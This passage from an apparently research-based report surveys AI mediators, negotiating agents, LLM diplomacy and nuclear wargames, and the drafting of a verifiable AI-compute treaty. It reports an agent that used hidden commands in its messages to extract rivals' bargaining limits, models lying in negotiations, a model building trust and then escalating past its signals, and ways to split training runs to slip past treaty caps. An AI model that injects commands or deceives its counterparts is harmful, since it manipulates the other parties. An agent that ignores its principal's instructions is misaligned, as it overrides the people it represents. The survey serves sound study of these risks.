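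Participants' opinions also changed. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. When 372 other people only read each other's opinions, agreement did not change. Agreement rose similarly when participants preferred the human mediator's text, so the increase may be due more to private mediation than to AI. In a representative sample of 200 people, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

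Endorsing a statement had no consequences for these people, and they had little reason to manipulate the process, but a government would have many reasons to do so. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements but 36% in the revised ones. A government that noticed this pattern would object to every first draft, even one it liked.

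This is an early result from a small model that was already dated in 2024. Later experiments have studied disputes in which the parties have something to divide, rather than differences of opinion. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI mediators with human ones and found that the AI did relatively better when the parties had more to gain from trading across issues. The evidence is fairly thin, since the effect on sellers' scores was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The AI also talked more about trade-offs, which may explain its advantage.

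*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested AI at an earlier stage, when a mediator prepares each party in private. The AI predicted people's preferences with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators. People's trust and confidence rose by similar amounts with AI and human mediators, but these feelings about preparation do not show that more disputes would end in agreement.

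### A tournament of negotiating agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested AI negotiators rather than mediators. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so the tournament compared only their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the total later passed 180,000.

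The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals, so in the tenancy and job negotiations, where the parties could trade across issues, they created more total value and earned more points themselves. But in the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents earned more points in the deals they reached, but those deals were worth less to the two sides combined.

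A hypothetical example shows how an agent can get worse terms and still earn more on average. If a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 50 points from each, it averages 40. A cold agent that earns 60 points per deal but reaches one only 60% of the time averages 36. In the study, warmth helped by preventing breakdowns and did little to improve the terms. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating anyway.

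The overall winner's instructions had the agent work out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed, so an agent can be good at both.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found a pattern like the one for dominance. It compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical programs in the same bargaining games. The statistical programs gained the most by making aggressive offers, which the other players frequently rejected. Players can recover from frequent rejections in a game with many chances to trade, but two governments may get only one serious attempt at a treaty.

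### Bargaining with hidden preferences

In the tasks closest to a bargaining assistant's job, each side has a private score sheet covering several issues. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 such negotiations between language models. Each negotiation had five issues with five options each, giving 3,125 possible packages, few enough for the researchers to score them all.

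The models reached agreement in 154 of the 160 negotiations. All but one of the 154 deals could have been changed to improve one side's score without lowering the other's, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. Every negotiation included an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, but the models missed the best outcome on it in 77% of deals. Picking at random from the packages both sides would accept would have missed it 75% of the time.

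The deals lost value mainly because the models were bad at working out what the other side wanted. They identified its top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. They also misjudged its reservation value, the least it would accept, by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale. Guessing 50 every time would have been slightly more accurate, since each side's reservation value was 30% of its best score. Deception had a smaller effect, as deals lost 19.5% of the joint value when the researchers told the models to be honest about their priorities and 21.6% when they allowed the models to mislead.

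The models also tended to attribute their own preferences to the other side. Li and colleagues gave a model the same transcript twice and changed only the model's own score sheet. The model identified the top priority of the negotiator it was reading about 67% of the time when its score sheet matched that negotiator's preferences, and 52% of the time when it reversed them. An assistant that read the American score sheet before the Chinese documents could misread China in the same way, much as American officials misread the Group of 77 in the seabed talks. Asking it to model China first would be a simple precaution.

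Stronger models negotiate much better than weaker ones. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from business school negotiation courses and compared the models with trained students. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models of different strengths on supply-chain bargaining.

| Negotiators | Average share of joint value lost |
|---|---|
| Flagship models, supply-chain bargaining (*When LLM Agents Negotiate*) | 1.1% |
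| Mid-tier models, supply-chain bargaining (*When LLM Agents Negotiate*) | 3.6% |
| Two copies of GPT-5, job offer (Zhu and colleagues) | 4.0% |
| Two business students, job offer (Zhu and colleagues) | 12.6% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, job offer (Zhu and colleagues) | 24.6% |
| Models from two families, five issues (Li and colleagues) | 20.5% |

The tasks and measures differ, so only the large gaps are informative. The job offer rows are the most comparable, and in them GPT-5 lost about a third as much as the students did. Some weaker models improved a lot when Zhu and colleagues added software that tracked the other side's apparent preferences and planned each round. Claude Opus 4.5's loss fell from 20% to about 10%, while GPT-5 had little room to improve. These models are from 2025, and newer ones probably do at least as well. The search is therefore close to solved for two parties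 and a handful of issues.

Negotiating is harder with more parties. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the best method scored only 0.62 out of 1 for finding deals acceptable to everyone.

Agreement rates may also be high partly because models concede readily. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested five models in price negotiations where a deal was possible. They closed between 86% and 98% of the deals, depending on the model and its role. In the standard example of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, strategic traders close only 56% of the deals worth making. The two settings differ, but these models gave up roughly half of the remaining surplus in every round. A government would probably tell its delegate to hold out longer, and would then miss more deals.

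### Secrets and bluffs

An AI delegate has to know a lot about its government's limits to negotiate well, but current agents often reveal such information. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in negotiations among several agents, found that agents often hinted at secrets and less often disclosed them in full. In a typical test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent selling a used car for $15,000 is told not to reveal its $12,000 minimum, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price it would accept.

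An opponent can also attack the agent directly. In the tournament run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that claimed the most value used commands hidden in its messages to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever one of them offered less than its revealed limit, the attacker replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated it among the worst agents to deal with. A foreign ministry could limit the damage by keeping its minimum acceptable terms out of any system that reads the other side's messages and having officials check each proposal against those terms.

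That would not stop leaks through the offers themselves. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four sources: the timing of replies, the size of concessions, the path they follow and how quickly offers settle. Suppose a seller's agent asks for 100, then 80, then 70. If the buyer guesses that each concession is half the remaining distance to the seller's limit, it can work out that the limit is 60. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the other side has to see the offers. A neutral mediator that showed the parties only finished packages would reveal much less.

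Zhu and colleagues found that agents also lie when negotiating, at rates from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share. Lying was often more common when only price was at stake. For o4-mini-high, the rate rose from 6% in negotiations over several issues to 47% in those over price alone, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

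### When one side has the stronger model

A better model usually gets a better deal. In Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, buyers with the weaker agent tended to pay around 2% more than they would have in an even match. Two percent of the price can be a large part of what the parties are bargaining over. If a seller would accept $960 and a buyer would pay $1,040, an extra 2%, or about $20, is a quarter of the gain from trade. Some agents also ignored their instructions, including one that agreed to pay $900 for a phone when the buyer hoped to spend $500.

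The advantage depends on what the parties are negotiating. Based on Zhu and colleagues' skill scores, GPT-5 would take about 73% of the surplus from the weakest model, ERNIE 4.5, when they negotiate a single price, but only about 55% when they negotiate several issues. Students also did better against GPT-5 when there were several issues, getting 54% of the surplus in a multi-issue job negotiation compared with 40% in a price negotiation. However, the 54% was not significantly different from an even split, and the students had just received coaching for the job negotiation.

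If the same holds for states, a government with a weaker assistant should bring in other issues rather than negotiate over a single number, such as a ceiling on computing power.

An uneven split would also make a treaty harder to keep. In the repeated game described earlier, the two states together gain 4 points per period by choosing restraint over racing. Dividing that gain 73 to 27 leaves them with about 3.9 and 2.1 points, almost the same as the lopsided deal of 4 and 2. If a state used a superior assistant to win a very favourable treaty, its rival might therefore have little reason to comply.

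### What carries over to states

Negotiators in laboratory experiments usually have fixed payoffs, a deal that both sides could accept, and automatic enforcement, but governments may have none of these. Like the INSPIRE exercises of the 1990s, these experiments mainly test how well negotiators search for a deal and communicate.

The high agreement rates are less impressive because the reservation values were low. Li and colleagues set them at 30% of each side's best score, which is even easier to meet than the 40 points each party needed in the earlier example, where a crude split was enough. Suppose the best package is worth 150 points to the two sides combined. A deal that loses 20.5% of this is worth about 119 points, which can satisfy two parties who need 30 points each but not two who need 60. With higher reservation values, the same poor search would have produced far fewer agreements.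 Raising these values step by step would show how much a better search increases the chance of a deal, not just its quality.

Experimenters should also include cases with no possible deal. Zhu and colleagues screened models with a case in which a buyer wants complete freedom to use a site and the seller insists on preserving its current use. They kept only models that walked away every time. Some of these models still later accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal, including ERNIE 4.5 in about 5% of cases. The site case is also easier than most real ones, because no price could reconcile the two sides' requirements. When two governments are both exaggerating their limits, it is hard to tell from outside whether a deal is possible.

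The most useful change would be to remove automatic enforcement. After reaching a deal, each side would secretly choose in every round whether to comply, and would earn more by cheating until the other side noticed. The parties could agree to inspections, but an inspection would also reveal a weakness in the inspected side that the other could exploit for points. The board game Diplomacy, which Meta's AI system CICERO learned to play, also lets players break their promises, but it does not let them write inspections into a treaty.

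Researchers could compare four groups, varying whether players have an AI assistant and whether agreements are enforced automatically. They would measure each side's points after 20 rounds rather than the number of deals signed. If the assistant helped only when enforcement was automatic, it would be solving only the search problem. If it still helped when the parties could cheat, perhaps by suggesting more even splits or inspections that revealed less, that would be the first good evidence that it could ease a commitment problem. The players should be people competing for real money, since a language model's willingness to keep a promise may be weak evidence of a government's.

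## Language models in simulated diplomacy and crisis wargames

In a scored bargaining task, a model decides only what to offer and when to accept. Researchers have also put models in charge of simulated states that can lie, build weapons and attack each other. A bargaining assistant would have a different job, but it might need to predict what a rival leader would do, and some of these games test that ability.

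### Diplomacy with and without talking

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and negotiate in private before each move. In 2022 Meta's CICERO reached human-level play by combining a language model for conversation with planning software. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credits CICERO's success mostly to better strategy, not better communication. Players can also communicate through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, another Meta system built for a version of the game that forbids talking, signalled cooperation with moves that had no tactical purpose.

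Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of the same small model. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its forces grew, although players usually turn against whoever is getting stronger. It scored about the same as Kimi-K2, another strong model, when players could talk, but clearly higher when the researchers banned talking. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would mean that its promises restrained it even though nothing enforced them.

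In another experiment, every other player began as Turkey's enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over by a method the researchers chose. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. The other players were all copies of one small model, which may be easier to fool than a human diplomat. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a model would choose to lie, because the researchers told the model playing Turkey to do so.

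Small changes in the instructions had large effects. One model, told that holding a position never wins, left its units in place 24% of the time instead of 59%. Another won nine of ten games with the aggressive instructions, up from three of ten.

### Eight countries and 27 actions

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game closer to real foreign policy. Eight fictional countries, loosely based on real ones, interacted for 14 simulated days, and in each run the same language model played all eight. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. They tested five models from three starting points (an invasion, a cyberattack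 and no conflict at all) and ran each combination ten times.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. When there was no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Countries built up their forces in every scenario, although they could have gained political stability by disarming.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version's explanations included "We have it! Let's use it."

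The researchers gave some countries the goal of overturning the world order and others the goal of defending it. They acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study models without conflicting goals, and that other prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive. An arms race between countries told to compete is weak evidence about what a model would do if two governments asked it for a compromise.

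### Comparing models with experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. Also in 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 107 national security experts and two OpenAI models the same simulated crisis in *Human vs. Machine*. The experts worked in 21 teams, and each model simulated teams of six. Both sets of teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, in which an American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew.

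GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The models' differences from the experts could be dangerous. Including three presidential priorities in the briefing, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, raised the share of games in which GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels by about 17 percentage points.

The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team chose. An assistant with this weakness could not model the factions in a government, so it would misjudge which deals the government could get approved at home. The researchers expected more capable models to simulate better discussions, and the two models they tested are now very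 old.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a much longer crisis. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional nuclear powers resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable.

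Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It declared an intended action, called a signal, and privately chose its real action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions and shifted territory towards the side that had chosen the more forceful one.

A five-point lead in territory won the game outright. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won.

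The models chose from an escalation ladder of 30 options, adapted from the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne numbered them from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the pre-crisis lines, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. An action at the nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that would raise it by up to three steps, and only the side that had the accident would know the escalation was unintended.

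News coverage has tended to conflate the rates of very different kinds of nuclear action. For each level, the table shows the share of each model's games in which that model reached it, and the share of all games in which at least one side did.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
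| Tactical use, such as a nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat, such as targeting cities and demanding surrender | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic war, an attack on the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% | 3 cases |

Gemini deliberately chose strategic war in one of the three cases where it occurred. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident turned its choice into all-out war.

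The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne counted every action rated 450 or above as tactical use, but threats against cities are rated 850 and 950, so a model could be counted without firing anything. He mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Tactical strikes were still common, and the models mostly discussed them as a practical tool.

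### What deadlines changed

Nine games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a stated deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It passed the tactical threshold in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games, compared with six of six open-ended games.

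This fits the repeated game described earlier, since neither side can punish the other after the last turn. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game ran all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

Payne admits he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. One briefing said survival required "decisive nuclear action", and another said "all options must be considered". The least loaded of the deadline scenarios was a contest for mineral deposits, in which whoever held more territory after 15 turns would take everything. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too and won both of its games, so the deadline probably mattered. Governments might see their own race in a similar way if they believed that the first country to build a very powerful AI system would win everything.

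### Signals, actions and surprises

Claude's actions matched its signals 72% of the time, GPT-5.2's 75% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's match rate was 84% for mild actions, but when it took actions between 200 and 500 on the ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne calls this a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

The word "deception" needs care because Payne's paper gives two accounts of when a rival saw a signal. In one passage, the rival had to decide whether to trust the signal before seeing the action. In another, the rival saw the signal only on the next turn, when the action was already known. If the second account is right, a signal could build or damage a reputation but could not mislead the rival about the move it announced.

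The models predicted each other's moves well until an opponent changed its behaviour. Two-thirds of Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of its opponent's actual move. In one game, though, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still forecast a milder move than the attack that came. A bargaining assistant that estimated a government's limits from its past conduct could make the same mistake just before an election or a treaty's expiry.

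### Why nobody conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, and when the models de-escalated, they did so by using less force. The most conciliatory option they chose was a return to the pre-crisis lines, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9% of the total.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give way, or that models treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. Territory moved towards the side that acted more forcefully, so a state that conceded normally lost ground for nothing in return. The game was also purely distributive, so no settlement could leave both sides better off. A model that never concedes under those rules might still trade concessions in talks where both sides can gain.

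Threats did not work well either. Payne counted 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them.

### How much depends on the design

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, reply that treating such contests as wargames is a "category error". A wargame studies human judgement by putting people under pressure and questioning them afterwards about their reasons, while a game between two models produces data about models. Payne partly agrees, since he presents his results as machine psychology, but he also hopes that simulations could help strategists once researchers know where models and people differ. His study had no human players, so it cannot show where they differ.

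Panda and Reddie also suggest a reason why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear crisis or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on others believing it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that aren't in any model's training data. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but unproven. If it is right, it would be a serious problem for a bargaining assistant, which would learn about a rival mainly from the rival's public statements.

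Other studies support the point about design. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and its nuclear strikes stopped. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, so the model may have become easier to coerce.

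*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to say whether a state should launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used 151 short scenarios instead of a long contest. They varied which real state had to decide, and asked eight models for a recommendation five times each. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but actual strikes made up less than 2% of answers for every model. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, so a single run is weak evidence of what a model tends to recommend.

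Twenty-five of the scenarios asked whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM refused 72% of the time and Gemini 69%, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half of their answers. The researchers then repeated a few of these questions and let the models reject both options and write their own. The models wrote their own option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that offering only two options can make a model look more opposed to agreement than it is. Proposing conditions is also much closer to what a bargaining assistant would do than choosing between two fixed options.

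### An AI Russia against NATO officers

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025, in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Each turn, the AI had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then produce a single national decision.

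The AI, playing Russia, consistently applied pressure just short of open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The allies then split between those who wanted to press on and those who urged restraint, which is the kind of argument a human team in the same role would have hoped to cause.

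The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the AI too calm. It never made a nuclear threat or overreacted, whereas the experts expected more brinkmanship and greater sensitivity to humiliation. Payne's models, by contrast, had made nuclear threats in every game. The two wargames used different models and also rewarded opposite behaviour, since Payne's gave territory to the more forceful side and the George Mason prompt subtracted points for the risk of escalation. Neither result shows how the Russian government would behave.

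The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a "safety zone" with a 1974 maritime convention that contains no such provision. A supervisor was checking for obvious errors, but it was the Latvian attaché who pointed out the problem with the convention. In treaty talks, a mistake like that could end up in a draft clause.

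### Can a model stand in for the other side?

None of these studies tested a model whose task was to find terms for two parties and leave the decision to them. They show how models act as leaders or advise one side, usually in a contest, so they provide little evidence about whether an assistant with this narrower task would make talks more dangerous. They are more useful for judging whether a delegate could rehearse a negotiation against a simulated rival.

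The evidence so far on whether models can imitate particular leaders is discouraging. Payne had each model play both states, and its style of play stayed much the same whichever leader's profile it received. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier found something similar with simulated players described as pacifists or sociopaths. A simulated Chinese or American president may therefore reflect the model more than the president. Running several models several times would at least show when they disagree, but they could all share an error learned from the same books and speeches.

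An inaccurate simulation of a rival government could make the assistant miss a possible deal. In the earlier example with two issues, one government needs 85 points and its rival needs 55, and terms exist that give them 85 and 60. If the simulated rival holds out for 65, the assistant will report that no agreement is possible. If the simulated rival accepts 45, the assistant may recommend an offer that the real government rejects.

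Wolfe concedes that it is inherently difficult to check whether an AI's portrayal of an adversary is accurate. But a government could run a useful test on its own by having a model portray the government's leaders using only public documents, then asking officials who know the leaders' private positions to judge the result. If the model made their government look more stubborn than it is, the officials would have reason to doubt its portrayal of the other side.

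## Drafting limits on AI that can be verified

After negotiators choose a package, somebody has to write it out as a treaty, and each government will check what the text lets the other side do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have already drafted a complete treaty limiting frontier AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress towards AI that is far smarter than people, possibly for decades. They accept that the political will does not exist yet, and they call their numbers guesses. The draft is still useful because it contains the kind of detail a bargaining assistant would have to produce.

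### What the draft would limit

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would run the monitoring. The main limits are on AI chips and on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's parameters. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100.

| What is limited | Threshold | Rule |
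|---|---|---|
| A training run | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| A training run | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs a report and approval in advance |
| A set of chips in one place or linked together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

These numbers depend on each other. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The largest set of chips that anyone could keep undeclared would therefore be too slow for a banned run. If negotiators raised the chip limit to 160 as a concession, an undeclared set could perform 10²⁴ operations in 73 days. An assistant should redo this calculation whenever either number changes.

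Governments would have 120 days to move all covered chips into declared sites and register their location, type and quantity. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

The cap of 10²⁴ is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen roughly threefold each year, so a fixed cap would allow better models every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. To check compliance with these restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

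The two governments would begin with confidence-building measures, such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs. They would not negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them until the third stage, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth.

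An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

However, the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could veto one of an American site. The accuser would then have only its own intelligence, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware, which the draft expressly allows. An assistant that traced each party's options through the procedure should find this gap. It could suggest that an inspection go ahead unless both governments vote to stop it. The change would take one line of text, but each government would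 lose a veto it probably wants.

### One clause taken apart

A verifiable provision must specify what it limits, who measures it, what the parties declare, what inspectors may see and what counts as a breach. The draft's article on AI training covers all five, with some gaps.

| Question | Answer in the draft | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity is limited? | Operations in a training run | Where one run ends and the next begins |
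| Who measures it? | The party estimates it in advance, and the technical body may monitor the run | The monitoring details, left to an annex, and the margin of error |
| What must a party declare? | All training code, all training data and the estimate, before the run starts | Runs below 10²² operations, which need no report |
| What may inspectors see? | The code, the data under supervision, and saved copies of the model on request | Whether the rival government receives those copies |
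| What counts as a breach? | Exceeding a cap, or training above 10²² operations without approval | What happens if the United States and China disagree |

The draft's lack of a margin of error could be dangerous. A developer might estimate a run at 9.9 × 10²³ operations and finish at 1.01 × 10²⁴, an error of 2%. Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised training above a limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, which is grounds for the sanctions and strikes described above. An assistant could propose a tolerance of, say, 5%, with a duty to stop and report any overshoot.

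The rules on what inspectors may see contradict each other. Under one article, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a saved copy of a model counts as information, an American company that gave one to the technical body would also be giving it to China. Few governments would sign without settling which rule takes priority.

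### Four runs that should count as one

Suppose a developer wants to spend 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on one model, 60% more than the cap of 10²⁴. It declares four runs of 4 × 10²³, each starting from the previous run's final parameters. Every run is below the cap, and the draft has no rule for adding them together.

The draft has some protection against this. Each run is large enough to need approval, so American and Chinese inspectors would see the plans and could refuse. The last three runs might also count as post-training, which would put each at four times the limit of 10²³. But the developer could reply that the model was still in pre-training, the general training that comes before a model is adapted to particular tasks. The commentary would support the developer, since it describes the post-training limit as meant for models older than the agreement. If the inspectors refused a run, the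 government behind it could say, with some reason, that it had followed the text.

The developer could also train four models separately and combine them, which would avoid the argument about post-training. Or it could train one model up to the cap and then post-train it ten times, using just under 10²³ operations each time, nearly doubling the total.

Scher and colleagues account for aggregation in their definition of a set of chips, which includes chips in different places that are "networked to perform workloads together". An assistant that compared the two definitions would probably notice that only the chip definition has such a rule. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that advances in training across many sites had opened a gap in the chip definition too, and recommended adding a limit on memory.

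A replacement for the training clause might read:

1. No party shall train a model, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to train one, using more than 10²⁴ operations in total.
2. The total includes all linked runs, whoever conducts them and wherever they take place.
3. Runs are linked if one starts from parameters that another produced, if they exchange parameter updates, or if anyone combines the parameters they produce.
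4. For a model that existed before this agreement, only later runs count, and their total must not exceed 10²³ operations.

The four runs now total 1.6 × 10²⁴ and break the first rule, whether the developer conducts them one after another or at the same time.

The new clause would also catch some innocent developers. If a company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²³ operations and a university adapts it with another 6 × 10²², the total is 1.01 × 10²⁴ and the university is in breach. Every model would therefore need a record of the compute already used to train it. The clause also doesn't count the compute used to generate training text written by other models. Ignoring that compute leaves a smaller loophole, but counting it would be close to impossible because so much online text now comes from AI. An assistant can explain this choice to the negotiators but should not make it for them.

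Inspectors would need much more evidence than before. To enforce the original clause, they had to count the operations in one run at one site. Now they would also need:

- proof of where each run started, perhaps by repeating its first stage with the declared code and data
- a lasting record of which models came from which, across companies and countries
- records of data passing between sites during training
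- reports on linked runs below 10²² operations, since slightly more than a hundred of them could add up to a banned total

Some of this evidence belongs to cloud companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls splitting a training run among several providers "compute structuring" and warns that it will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting up financial transactions to evade money-laundering rules. Banks have to look for such patterns among their own customers, but detecting compute structuring might require American and Chinese cloud companies to compare customer records with each other.

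The inspectors would also have to see more of each company's secrets. A count of operations reveals little about a model, but tracing its ancestry requires comparing its parameters with those of other models. A cryptographic fingerprint cannot replace this comparison, because any further training changes the fingerprint completely. Closing the loophole therefore worsens the transparency-security trade-off, unless something like Forethought's confidential auditor can compare the models and report only the result.

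### How well AI drafts and checks legal text

Most of the evidence on AI drafting comes from contracts. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small models write nearly 9,000 contract clauses, using prompts designed to provoke particular mistakes. They graded each clause by its worst defect, so good style could not make up for a missing exception.

| Grade | Share of clauses |
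|---|---|
| Ready to use | 23.9% |
| Generally safe | 16.8% |
| Ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| Problematic or possibly unenforceable | 22.9% |
| Highly dangerous | Less than 0.1% |

GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four models tested, wrote ready-to-use clauses 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the worst. Three AI models graded the clauses, including one of the four being tested, and people reviewed about a tenth of the results. The four tested models were cheap, and the best systems of late 2026 would probably do much better. But a treaty needs a very low error rate. If each clause had a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, a treaty with 100 clauses would still have a 63% chance of containing at least one unsound clause.

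The typical failure was a clause that looked professional but left something out. One limited a provider's liability to the fees paid, with no exception for fraud. The training clause in the draft agreement also reads well but doesn't cover what happens when there are four runs.

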